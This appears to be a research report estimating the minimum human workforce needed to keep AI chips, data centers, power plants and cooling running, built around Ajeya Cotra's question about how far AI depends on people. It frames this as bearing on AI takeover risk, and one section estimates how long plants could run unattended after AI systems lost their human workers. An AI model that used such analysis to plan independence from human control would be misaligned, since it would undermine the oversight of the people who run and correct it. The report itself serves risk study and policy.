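# The minimum human workforce needed to keep AI compute, power and cooling running

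## The question and how to count a workforce

AI systems run on specialised chips in data centers, which are buildings with heavy power feeds and large cooling plants. People operate those buildings and the power stations that supply them. They also repair or replace pumps and chips that fail, and when equipment wears out, people in mines, foundries and chip factories help make replacements. How large this workforce is, and how far it could shrink before the machines stopped, are mostly questions of labor statistics and engineering. Nobody appears to have published a count of the whole workforce.

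The question in its present form comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk* between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee. Cotra is a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra asked, "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" She wanted somebody to map the machines, power plants and workers behind AI, and to track the number as it changes. Her guess for today is tens of millions of people. Cotra studies whether AI systems could one day take control from humanity, and she thinks it matters a great deal to that question whether the systems depend on a million people or a thousand, though what such dependence implies is disputed.

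### From self-sufficient AI to a headcount

The question draws on a more demanding idea, that of a self-sufficient AI population. In a January 2026 post, Cotra defined this as a set of AI systems together with their physical infrastructure: the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Her test is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves until they reached hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died.

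To pass the test, the AIs would have to do two sorts of work. To stay switched on, they would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply, the buildings and the chips. To multiply, they could at first use better software to run more copies on the same hardware, but those gains would run out, and then they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centers and power plants. Being able to do this work would not be enough. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots while people still do the job by hand, and if those people died, the robots might not be built in time.

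Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no condition, and Cotra expects a period before it in which people still do odd tasks across the stack and nobody knows how replaceable they are. A headcount is a weaker milestone that is easier to measure. Self-sufficiency requires a count of zero, and a positive count shows how far off that is. Researchers can start estimating the count now from existing rosters, payrolls and labor statistics. Cotra and Lee discuss such weaker milestones, and Cotra expects one or more of them to bear more directly on policy than self-sufficiency does. She also wants to know how specialised the remaining people must be, since workers who can follow an AI's instructions through an earpiece are easier to find than chip engineers.

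The standard for this headcount is also weaker because it doesn't require growth. The count includes the people needed to maintain today's equipment at its present size, but excludes AI researchers and construction crews for new data centers.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds for any sector of the economy, based on output. "Adequacy" is the first point at which the sector would still produce something if every human were removed, which no major sector has reached. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans would, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. One of the sectors she considers is AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants. Her thresholds concern how much output would remain with no people, whereas a headcount is the fewest people who can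 sustain a fixed level of output.

Those workers need particular skills and have to be in particular places. If people died at random, control-room operators and lithography engineers would die along with everyone else, and the data centers would be in trouble long before the world's population fell to the size of the necessary workforce. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile. If a robot can do 99% of the work there, somebody still has to be at the mine for the remaining 1%, so automating most of a job doesn't necessarily remove most of the workers.

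The *core workforce* consists of the people who directly operate, repair and replace the equipment and its power, cooling, fuel and network supply. The *support workforce* consists of the farmers, doctors, teachers and others who keep the core workers alive and at work, and it must be calculated separately.

### The size of the compute base

The *compute base* is the stock of AI chips in service, together with the buildings, power and cooling that keep them running. The other estimates depend on its size, but the published figures for that size measure different things.

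One approach starts with electricity use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the world's data centers consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts (GW). Most of it went to email, video, banking and other ordinary services. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the IEA's split as 155 terawatt-hours in AI-focused data centers, or about 17.7 GW on average, and 330 in the rest. The AI-focused centers used roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity. The boundary between the two kinds of data center is blurred, and the total is also uncertain. S&P Global's figure for all data centers is about 60% higher, and cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, explains perhaps two-thirds of the difference.

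The other route starts from the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, added up the rated power of all the chips that the five largest designers had sold by the end of 2025. It then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. The result is about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW and the energy agency's 17.7 GW are closer than they look. Epoch AI's figure assumes that every chip sold is running at full power, but the large sites it tracks typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, and some chips had not been switched on yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. About 16 million of these were operating if installation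 takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Multiplying 30 GW by 16/20 and then by 60–80% gives 14 to 19 GW. This range matches the energy agency's figure partly by luck, because that figure is an average over a year in which the stock of computing power roughly tripled.

The 30 GW is better for estimating how many workers the buildings and equipment need, and the 155 terawatt-hours for estimating how many the fuel supply needs. This is because a transformer needs looking after whether or not it carries its full load.

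Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) counts roughly 20 million physical chips shipped by late 2025. The number of H100-equivalents matches this only by coincidence, since the stock mixes weaker and stronger chips. A technician spends about as long swapping a slow chip as a fast one, so repair work should scale with the number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates error bars of about 1.5 times in either direction and does not subtract retired chips.

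Some posts exist once per site, whatever its size, so the workforce also depends on how many sites the chips are spread across. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, an average of about 206 MW each. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest, Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW for the computing hardware alone. If cooling and other overhead add a fifth, about two dozen campuses of that size could hold the entire 30 GW.

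All 30 GW might not have to survive for "the AIs" to be unaffected, either. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that the company used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute. Somebody who wanted to keep only one leading developer's systems running could let most of the world's AI compute shut down. The number of data center workers needed would fall roughly in proportion, but the number of chip factory workers would not, because a factory needs most of its staff to make any chips at all.

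### Four kinds of work

The minimum workforce depends on how long it has to last, because different jobs can go undone for very different lengths of time.

The *operating crew* is the people on shift or on call who balance the grid, answer alarms, keep fuel moving and restart chillers that have tripped. If they walked away, the effects would appear within hours at some facilities and within weeks at the best automated ones. The *repair workforce* is everyone who fixes what breaks using parts that already exist. Their work can wait longer because data centers and power plants have spare units and parts. Failures accumulate for weeks or months before they disable something essential.

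The *replacement workforce* makes new chips, transformers, turbines and pumps for those beyond repair. If this workforce vanished tomorrow, the existing equipment would keep running as it aged and would need replacing over years. How long chips last is contested. Epoch's sales database gives only a rough estimate, that AI hardware generally lasts several years. Its overview of AI chips gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, but that measures when developers move to better chips, while the old ones still work. A minimum workforce would run chips until they failed, so using 3.9 years as their lifespan would overstate the labor of replacing them.

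The need to train new people builds up over decades. If working lives last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, a workforce that takes in no recruits loses about 2.5% of its original members each year, or a quarter in ten years. The loss causes problems sooner in small specialties, where three retirements may leave no one who knows a particular machine.

### From posts to people

A *post* is a job that someone must do at every hour of the day. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Workers take holidays, fall ill and attend training. If that uses 12% of their time, each covers the post for 35.2 hours a week, and filling it takes about 4.8 people.

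Longer weeks bring the number down quickly:

| Hours worked per week | People per post, no absences | People per post, 12% of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 56 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 84 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

On an 84-hour week, two people cover a post by alternating twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week. This cuts the staff of a post by more than half compared with normal rotation, but if one of them falls ill, the other has to work around the clock or leave the post empty. A crew on this pattern is a *skeleton crew*, the smallest that can keep a facility running for a limited time with some work put off. Any claim that a plant "runs on ten people" needs checking against this arithmetic, because ten people on normal rotation fill only about two posts, and if the claim means ten posts, the plant needs 48 people.

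Much repair work needs no posts at all. A technician who replaces failed servers on weekdays counts once.

### The headcount formula

For any one kind of equipment, the core workforce is

```
core = n × (o + m + h/L)
```

where *n* is the number of units, *o* the operators per unit (people, after the shift arithmetic), *m* the repairers per unit, *h* the person-years of labor that go into building one unit, and *L* the unit's life in years. The last term works as follows. If the units' ages are evenly spread, *n/L* of them wear out each year. Replacing them takes *n* × *h/L* person-years of labor every year, which is the same as that many people working full time. Adding up the results for chips, buildings, power plants, cables and so on gives the whole core workforce, provided that *h* includes the labor in parts and materials and that nobody enters the sum twice.

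This example uses invented numbers to compare the terms. Suppose a company has 100 identical data halls. Each hall has two posts at 4.8 people per post, so *o* is 9.6. Each hall also needs 5 repairers. Building a hall takes 600 person-years, and it lasts 20 years, so *h/L* is 30. The core workforce is 100 × (9.6 + 5 + 30) = 4,460 people, and two-thirds of them are making replacements, probably far from any data hall.

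In an emergency, the company puts its operators on 84-hour weeks, which brings *o* down to 4. It also defers half its repairs and stops replacing anything. The same halls then run with 100 × (4 + 2.5 + 0) = 650 people, about 15% of the former number, until the deferred work can't be put off any longer. Both figures are valid counts of the people the halls need, but for different lengths of time. Automating every operator's job would cut the normal workforce by 960 people, while making the halls last 30 years instead of 20 would cut it by 1,000, if older halls needed no extra repair.

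The formula does not fit AI equipment exactly. The chips' ages are not evenly spread: Epoch notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never failed. Replacement work would therefore be light for some years and then increase sharply. Shared infrastructure also makes it hard to decide which workers to count, because the grid that supplies a data center also supplies the town beside it. Assigning AI-focused data centers 0.5% of the world's power workers, in line with their share of the electricity, gives a low figure. Counting every worker on whom a particular data center's supply depends gives a much higher figure, which is closer to what Cotra asked because a control room cannot run with half a percent of its crew.

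In the formula, automation lowers the number of people per unit over time, while the buildout raises *n*, which is now growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity within a year. Power has grown more slowly because each generation of chips does more work per watt, but *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) still reports that data center power requirements are roughly doubling every year. The IEA projects slower growth, with AI-focused data centers tripling their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% a year, after a 50% rise in 2025. On that projection, assuming staffing in proportion to electricity use, the workforce per gigawatt would have to fall by two-thirds by 2030 to keep the total constant.

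## The people who run and repair a data center

Developers and local governments publish most data center staffing figures when they announce a project, and they don't all count the same groups of people. Forecasts for the large AI campus in Abilene, Texas, mostly fall between 0.3 and 1 worker per megawatt.

### The jobs on site

| Job | Ordinary week | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Server technicians | Replace failed chips, power supplies, cables and network parts, then test the servers | Computing capacity shrinks gradually |
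| Electrical engineers and electricians | Inspect switchgear and batteries, test backup power, isolate circuits so that others can work safely | Often nothing for months, until a breaker trips or the backup doesn't start |
| Cooling mechanics | Service pumps, chillers, fans and valves, and look for leaks | Halls overheat once more machines have failed than the spares can cover |
| Water-treatment staff | Test the coolant and add chemicals against corrosion and bacteria | Deposits clog the narrow channels that cool the chips |
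| Controls technicians | Recalibrate sensors and fix the systems that run pumps, valves and breakers | Automatic responses become unreliable, and small faults spread |
| Security guards | Check visitors and patrol the site | Nothing, unless somebody breaks in |
| Logistics staff | Receive shipments, order and store parts | Technicians run out of parts |
| Vendors' visiting engineers | Overhaul chillers and switchgear, and diagnose faults that defeat the site's own staff | Large machines stay broken after a serious fault |

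At a small site, one person may do several of these jobs. The visiting engineers work for equipment makers and each serve many sites, so a site's own headcount usually leaves them out.

Some of the jobs are quick to learn. Oracle will train data center technicians in New Mexico in 12 weeks, and recruits need no degree or experience, according to its *Project Jupiter* (2026). Cotra had this kind of worker in mind when she talked about people who follow an AI's instructions through an earpiece. Electrical work is harder to staff this way, because a mistake at high voltage can kill the worker or black out a hall. *Data Centers and the Local Workforce*, a white paper from the labor-market data company Lightcast, found that electrical engineering appeared in 11% of job postings for data center technicians and engineers but only 3% of the profiles of people in the field.

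### Staff per building and per megawatt

Industry representatives told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center may have about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors. This estimate describes data centers in general. George Mason University's *STEP Brief 05 Data Centers* (2026) gives the same figures, so it probably isn't an independent estimate.

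Lightcast reviewed several economic reports and found 50 to 400 permanent staff per data center, without tying the number to size. CloudBurst's planned campus in Guadalupe County, Texas, is close to the Virginia ratio. The Real Deal's *Cloudburst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026) reports 480 jobs for 10 to 12 buildings of up to 250,000 square feet, or 40 to 48 jobs per building.

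Oracle, which runs data centers for OpenAI, promised in a fact sheet (Oracle, 2025) more than 1,600 permanent on-site jobs at a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that will have 10 buildings and 3.7 million square feet. That is about 108 workers per 250,000 square feet, twice the Virginia figure. The company promised more than 1,500 for four buildings in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, but its agreements there require only 775 permanent jobs. Both campuses will generate their own electricity from gas, and the promised totals may include the power plant crews.

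Contracts can require data centers to employ very few people. WTAW's *Bryan City Council Approves A Tax Abatement Agreement* (2026) describes a $298 million data center project in Bryan, Texas, whose owner must eventually hire at least five full-time employees. Cities use such minimums to decide whether an owner keeps a tax break, not to estimate how many people it takes to run the building.

### The Abilene campus

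The best-documented case is the first site of Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The developer Crusoe is constructing eight buildings there, with a total of about 4 million square feet and 1.2 GW of capacity. In March 2026, Crusoe had finished two and expected to finish the other six by the end of the year, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). The staffing figures for the whole campus are therefore forecasts or promises.

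The lowest figure, 57 full-time jobs, comes from city documents on OpenAI's Stargate data center in Texas. Bloomberg News reported in January 2025 that the project had to create at least that many jobs, and noted that the final number could be higher. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's $100 Billion Stargate Data Center in Texas* claimed in its headline that the site would "only employ 57 people".

The figure of 100 covers the first phase. TEDC (2024), a Texas economic development association, projected 100 highly skilled jobs for it, and a Crusoe spokesperson told Bloomberg News to expect more than 100, including people who operate the gas turbines on site. According to Built In's *Crusoe Enters $3.4B Joint Venture to Build AI Data Center in Texas*, this phase has two buildings with 206 MW of capacity and room for up to 100,000 AI chips.

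The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) gives a minimum of 50 jobs per building. The forecast rose to 400 direct jobs when the plan grew to eight buildings. In its *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for a state award, the corporation called the project's targets "intentionally conservative benchmarks".

Oracle's fact sheet of September 2025 gives the highest figure, nearly 1,700 jobs on site. That includes jobs at a possible 600 MW expansion nearby, which Oracle and OpenAI dropped in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. If staffing is proportional to power, the original 1.2 GW accounts for 1,700 × 1.2/1.8, or about 1,130 jobs. Five months later, KTTZ's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026) reported that Oracle's representatives expected 1,000 long-term jobs. Losing the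 expansion would explain most of the drop from 1,700 to 1,000. Microsoft has since taken over a project next door with two buildings and a power plant, whose workers would add to the total.

| Forecast | What it covers | Capacity | Workers per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Minimum in the city's agreement | up to 1,200 MW | 0.05 |
| 100 | First two buildings | 206 MW | 0.49 |
| 400 | Direct jobs in eight buildings | 1,200 MW | 0.33 |
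| 1,000 | Long-term jobs at the project | 1,200 MW | 0.83 |
| 1,700 | Eight buildings and the dropped expansion | 1,800 MW | 0.94 |

Contractors may explain much of the remaining gap between 400 and 1,000. At the Virginia ratio, 4 million square feet would need 800 workers, about 400 of them contractors and 400 direct employees. The development corporation's figure is for "direct jobs", which may leave contractors out. That figure is also a minimum, while Oracle has a reason to give a high forecast, because Abilene residents complain about rents and the city has cut the project's property taxes by 85%.

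The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) gives a still larger figure of 2,354 jobs. That figure includes jobs the campus would support in local shops, restaurants and other businesses, so it doesn't measure how many people it takes to keep the machines running.

At 0.33 to 0.94 workers per megawatt, the whole 30 GW compute base would employ roughly 10,000 to 28,000 people on site. Older and smaller sites probably need more workers per megawatt, because each needs its own guards and control desk. These figures assume normal staffing, and a skeleton crew could be much smaller.

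### Replacing failed chips

Most chip errors don't require a repair. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analyzes two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large computing system with three types of Nvidia AI chip (GPUs). The average time between errors was over 30 times longer for the chips' memory than for the rest of their hardware. The least reliable component was a small processor that helps manage the chip. Errors in the links between chips did not always stop the running job, because the hardware could detect them and try again.

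The researchers also simulated larger clusters and found that these would need 5–20% more capacity than the job requires, to cover for chips that were out of service. A cluster with enough spare servers can move a job off a broken machine at night and leave the repair for the day shift.

Technicians' workload depends on how many parts need hands-on repair, which is smaller than the number of errors. Suppose 5% of chips need such repair each year. A site with 100,000 chips would then have 5,000 chip repairs a year. If cables, power supplies and other parts together need as many, the total would be 10,000 repairs a year, or about 27 a day. At four hours each, including diagnosis and testing, these repairs would take about 770 hours a week, or 22 technicians working 35.2 hours each.

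The assumed rates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If failures were twice as common and each repair took twice as long, the site would need 88 technicians. If both were halved, it would need five or six.

The middle estimate looks plausible beside the forecast of 100 workers for Abilene's first two buildings, which can hold the same number of chips. *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI's biggest data centre* (Hemmadi, 2025) gives a figure of up to 50,000 Nvidia "computers" for each of the other six buildings. If each computer is a single chip, the full campus will have up to 400,000 chips and need about 88 repair technicians, fewer than a tenth of the 1,000 workers Oracle expects. Some of those computers may hold two chips, which would make that share larger. Even so, a robot that could replace any server part would leave most of the site's jobs in place.

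### When cooling stops

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. In the newest AI data halls, pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The warm liquid passes its heat to a second loop of water, which carries it to chillers or large radiators outside. Fans still cool the other components.

A closed loop circulates the same liquid for years, which cuts water use but still leaves work for water-treatment staff. Oracle expects each Abilene building to use about 12,625 gallons a year to maintain its cooling system and coolant quality. Leaks, trapped air and corrosion can all reduce the flow to the chips.

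How fast a hall overheats depends on which part of the cooling system stops. A tonne of water absorbs about 4.2 megajoules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the chillers fail but the pumps keep running, and the loop holds 10 tonnes of water per megawatt of chips, the water warms by one degree every 42 seconds and by 20 degrees in 14 minutes. Larger tanks of cold water would slow the warming.

A pump failure leaves much less time because the liquid stops flowing. If a chip draws 1 kilowatt, and the chip, its plate and the liquid inside absorb 400 joules per degree, the temperature rises by 2.5 degrees a second, or 40 degrees in 16 seconds. A technician could not reach the hall in that time, so automatic controls have to start a backup pump or shut down the servers. Because chips also slow down or switch off when they overheat, a cooling failure usually stops the computing without destroying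 the hardware. People then have to find the fault and restart the hall.

Restarting can take days even at a fully staffed site. Tom's Hardware reports that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling equipment at Abilene and took several buildings offline for more than a day. The outage lasted that long even though the operators had money, contractors and strong reasons to hurry.

### Running without people on site

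Data center operators already do part of the work remotely. Lightcast found that 10.2% of postings for data center technicians and engineers in 2025 were for remote jobs, up from 6.7% in 2022. A remote worker or an AI agent can restart a server, move a workload to another machine or diagnose a fault from sensor readings, but neither can stop a leak.

Robots can do some of the physical work when the parts are uniform. They have fetched cartridges in tape libraries for decades. General repair is harder because a robot has to work around cables and hoses. Recent hiring suggests that robots haven't taken over this work. Lightcast counted 27,650 job postings worldwide for data center technicians and engineers in the six months to February 2026, 23% more than in the previous six. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, expects the company to hire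 nearly 8,000 people for its AI data centers in four states.

At the assumed failure rate of 5% a year, a site that nobody repairs would still have about 90% of its chips working after two years. The usable share could fall much faster, however, if one broken chip takes a whole server out of use. With eight chips per server, about a third of the servers would contain a failed chip after one year, and a site with 10% spare servers would use them up in three months. Software that can work around a dead chip would therefore make the site last much longer.

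Pumps, chillers and breakers could stop a hall much sooner, because thousands of chips depend on each of them. Suppose a campus has 100 halls, each with five cooling pumps of which it needs four, and a pump runs for five years on average before it fails. Without repairs, a hall would stop when its second pump failed, which would take more than two years on average. But the first of the 100 halls would probably stop after about two months, and about 22 would have stopped after a year.

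That calculation assumes that every backup pump starts automatically and that nothing else breaks. A tripped chiller that somebody has to reset by hand could shut down a hall on the first day. But three or four mechanics with a stock of spare pumps could keep up with the repairs in the example, where the campus's 500 pumps fail about 100 times a year, or twice a week.

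## Operating crews of power plants

Even a fully staffed data center stops when its electricity supply fails and its backup fuel runs out, so the core workforce also includes power plant crews. A large nuclear plant has several hundred people on site, while a solar farm may have one.

### Staff per plant and per gigawatt

*Quantifying Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Generating Technologies* (Jenson, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people work on site at a typical US plant of each type. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) made a broader estimate to predict how pollution rules affect jobs.

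| Type | Typical plant | Staff inside the fence | Staff inside the fence per GW | Wider estimate, jobs per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1,000 MW | 544 | 544 | 816 |
| Coal | 1,000 MW | 143 | 143 | 235 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 600 MW | 25 | 42 | 133 |
| Simple gas turbine | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | 109 |
| Hydro | 100 MW | 3 | 30 | 527 |
| Wind | 300 MW | 14 | 47 | 213 |
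| Solar | 50 MW | 1.2 | 24 | 286 |
| Batteries | 70 MW | no data | no data | no estimate |

A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, while a simple gas turbine wastes that heat. The hydro figure in the last column corrects an apparent error in EPA's published table, which gives 2,746 jobs per gigawatt. The hydro and geothermal rows seem to have been swapped, and EPA's own inputs give about 527 for hydro. EPA also assigns coal, gas and hydro plants some jobs per unit of electricity generated, which this report's table omits.

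The two columns differ mainly because they count different sets of workers. For most plant types, EPA took the number of jobs from a survey of the whole industry and divided them between building plants, maintaining them and generating electricity, in proportion to spending. The survey includes consultants, manufacturers and traders, and in 2017 only 66% of the nuclear workers in it had jobs at utilities. For nuclear plants, EPA relied mostly on staffing data from the plants, which helps explain why its figure is only 1.5 times the laboratory researchers', compared with 12 times for solar and 18 times for hydro.

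Official employment counts for hydro fall between the two. Lightcast's *Electric Power Generation* reproduces US government data for 2011, which show 19,833 workers at 816 hydro establishments. Dividing these workers by the 79 GW of hydro capacity in EPA's data gives about 250 per gigawatt. The low figure of 30 may be right for a modern, remotely controlled dam, but it leaves out the remote operators and the mechanics who travel between dams. The evidence for it is also weak, because Jenson and colleagues adjusted their hydro and solar estimates using news reports and conversations with utility managers.

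### The crew of a nuclear plant

For a single operating US reactor, the federal rule 10 CFR 50.54(m) requires at least four operators licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on every shift, two of whom must be senior operators. *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses* also requires a licensed operator at the controls at all times and a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running. In a 1980 letter, NRC explained that a site needs two senior operators so that the shift supervisor can walk around the plant while the other senior operator stays in the control room.

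Filling the four posts takes about 19 people at 4.8 people per post, or would take eight or nine on 84-hour weeks. Each shift also includes guards and unlicensed workers who operate valves and pumps around the plant. NRC's *Issue 175* summarizes a study of shift staffing from the 1990s. At every plant surveyed, the technical specifications, which are part of the license, required only the legal minimum of licensed operators. Plants also set crew sizes in their own administrative rules, and those sizes varied widely for both licensed and unlicensed staff. The plants' owners had not chosen their staffing levels systematically, so today's rosters are weak evidence of how many people a reactor physically needs.

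A reactor can briefly run with fewer operators than the legal minimum. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a lapse in 1993 at the Byron station, where no senior operator was in the control room for 22 minutes while one of the two reactors was at full power. The operators at the controls didn't notice until a colleague called to speak to the missing supervisor. There was no emergency during those 22 minutes, so the lapse is weak evidence of what a crew needs in one.

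Most of a nuclear plant's staff don't operate the reactor. EPA cites a case study of one plant with 724 employees. Of these, 454 worked in operations, which included maintenance and technical support. Another 137 worked in licensing and engineering, and the remaining 133 in administration, management and legal work. In an emergency, much of the licensing and office work could stop for months.

EPA also fitted equations to staffing data from US plants, where *MW* is the capacity of the whole plant:

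```
employees on site  = 328 + 0.3235 × MW
employees off site =  17 + 0.0363 × MW
contractors        =  85 + 0.0263 × MW
```

For 1,000 MW these give 816 people, and for 2,000 MW they give 1,202. Doubling the capacity increases the staff by less than half because reactors on one site can share guards, workshops and managers. Jenson and colleagues' data show the same pattern. The small Ginna plant in New York had 700 employees for 581 MW, or 1.2 per megawatt, while four large plants in Illinois together had 0.38 per megawatt.

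A nuclear plant also needs a large temporary workforce every year or two, when it shuts down a reactor to replace part of the fuel. During this *refueling outage*, workers do repairs and inspections that they can't do while the reactor is running. The American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations* puts the typical outage at three to four weeks, with tens of thousands of separate activities.

The Columbia plant in Washington state added about 1,400 temporary workers to its 1,000 permanent employees for a 40-day outage (Associated Press, 2021). Arkansas Nuclear One, which has two reactors, brought in more than 1,200 contract workers to help its 1,100 staff refuel one of them, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Nuclear facilities in Arkansas, Illinois go offline for planned refueling maintenance*. The trade publication NS Energy reports more than 2,200 workers for an outage at Peach Bottom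 in Pennsylvania that the site's vice president called its largest in recent years.

Crews brought in for refueling outages add less to the average workforce than to the peak. Columbia replaced about a third of its fuel, which had been used for six years, so it presumably refuels every two years. Spread over two years, 1,400 people working 40 days equal about 77 people working full time (1,400 × 40 / 730). The same travelling workers can serve many reactors in turn. A plant could delay an outage for a while, but its aging fuel would produce less and less power.

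Newer reactors may need smaller crews. In 2005 guidance, the NRC noted that designs cooled by natural forces such as gravity and convection give operators more time to respond to a fault, so part of the crew could be on call. More recent NRC guidance on Part 53, a new set of rules, allows a company to propose its own minimum number of licensed operators. Federal regulations (eCFR) still require that licensed operators be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working.

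### Shift crews at coal and gas plants

The published totals for coal and gas plants don't separate shift crews from maintenance staff, but the split can be roughly estimated from the number of people who must be on duty at all times. Suppose a 1 GW coal plant needs eight, with three in the control room and five looking after the boiler, turbines, coal yard and ash equipment. Covering those posts around the clock requires about 38 of its 143 staff, leaving about 105 for maintenance, laboratory work and management. If a 600 MW combined-cycle plant needs two people on duty at all times, covering their posts requires about 10 of its 25 staff.

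If everyone worked 84-hour weeks with no absences, the same posts would need 16 people at the coal plant and four at the gas plant. Either crew could keep its plant running until something broke that the crew couldn't fix. Most plants have major overhauls only every few years, so the contractors and turbine makers' engineers who do them could stay away during a short emergency.

Most of the difference between the two plants comes from the fuel. In Jenson and colleagues' data, a coal plant burns about 0.65 tons per megawatt-hour, so a 1 GW plant at full power burns about 650 tons an hour. People on site have to move this coal from the stockpile, grind it and remove the ash. A gas plant gets its fuel through a pipe, and the workers who keep the gas flowing are off site.

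### Operating plants from a distance

A 100 MW hydro plant with a staff of three must run unattended for much of the week, because three people can't fill even one post around the clock. The same is true of a solar farm with 1.2 workers. The US Energy Information Administration notes that wind and solar farms create few permanent maintenance jobs.

Operators in a distant control center can start and stop these plants, adjust their output and reset minor faults, and one person can watch many plants. Counts of staff inside the fence exclude these operators, but there are few of them. If a center with ten posts controlled 10 GW of plants, it would need 48 people, or about five per gigawatt. AI systems could plausibly do much of this work, since it consists of reading sensors and sending commands.

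Workers still have to visit power plants to do the physical work. At a hydro plant, they clear branches and ice from the intake screens, replace worn seals and check the dam for leaks. Wind technicians climb the tower to grease bearings and replace the motors that adjust the angle of the blades, and they need a crane to change a gearbox. At solar farms, workers replace failed inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid, and cut back plants that shade the panels. At battery sites, they maintain the cooling systems and fire alarms.

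Some faults also require a visit even when nothing needs replacing. After a serious electrical fault, protective equipment usually keeps the circuit disconnected until somebody inspects it, because switching it back on could start a fire or destroy the generator.

### How long plants would run unattended

In online arguments about AI takeover, some people claim that nuclear and hydro plants could run unattended for weeks or months. If so, AI systems that had lost their human workers would have some time to find replacements. Companies don't test how long working plants can run unattended, so the times in this table are rough estimates based on how the machines work. They assume that nobody visits the site, but that remote controls, gas pipelines and the grid still function.

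| Type | Likely running time | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Hours to about a day | Empty coal bunkers, blocked grinding mills, ash |
| Nuclear | Days to weeks | Automatic shutdown after a fault |
| Combined-cycle gas | Days to weeks | Faults in the steam system, poor water quality |
| Simple gas turbine | Weeks to a few months | Clogged air filters, low oil, vibration |
| Hydro | Weeks to months | Debris in the intake, overheated bearings, a fault that locks the generator out |
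| Batteries | Weeks to months | Cooling failures, fire |
| Wind | Months, with falling output | Faults in one turbine after another |
| Solar | Months to years, with falling output | Failed inverters, dirt, plants |

It is doubtful that a nuclear plant could run for long without its crew. A freshly refueled reactor has enough fuel for well over a year, so fuel would not be the limit. NS Energy reports that an 898 MW reactor ran for 400 days in a row, but it had a full staff who could correct small faults before they grew.

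Reactors stop unexpectedly even with a full staff. NukeWorker's *Fall 2026 Outage Data* (2026) lists eight automatic or manual emergency shutdowns (trips) and six other unplanned outages across the US fleet. If the season lasts three months and the fleet has 92 reactors, each reactor has an unplanned stop about every 20 months. If an unattended reactor stopped 20 times as often, it would run for about a month on average before stopping. The factor of 20 is a guess, and a factor of 100 would give six days.

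Output could also decline before a trip. In the most common type of US reactor, operators gradually dilute the boron in the cooling water to make up for used fuel. If nobody did this, and no automatic system took over, the water would cool and the plant would produce less power.

Automation doesn't remove the need for people, because it is designed mainly to keep the reactor safe. In its 2005 guidance, the NRC expected new control systems to return a plant to normal or bring it to a safe shutdown without an operator. A shutdown protects the fuel but leaves the data center without power, and somebody has to find the fault before the reactor can restart.

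Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. A reactor that generates 1 GW of electricity produces about 3 GW of heat, and a day after shutdown the fuel still gives off roughly 0.5% of that, or 15 MW. Older plants need outside electricity or diesel generators to run the pumps that remove this heat. If the grid failed, the diesel would typically last about a week without deliveries, and the nuclear fuel could then melt.

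Hydro plants fit the claim better. They have no fuel to handle, their machinery turns slowly, and many already run without staff at night. A dam with clean water and a steady flow could plausibly run for months without staff, but a plant on a river full of autumn leaves might stop in days.

Wind and solar farms consist of many small units, so faults reduce their output gradually. If each wind turbine developed a fault that needed a visit once every six months on average, about 37% would still be running after six months without repairs. With remote resets and some luck, a solar farm could last much longer, since panels have no moving parts apart from the motors that tilt them.

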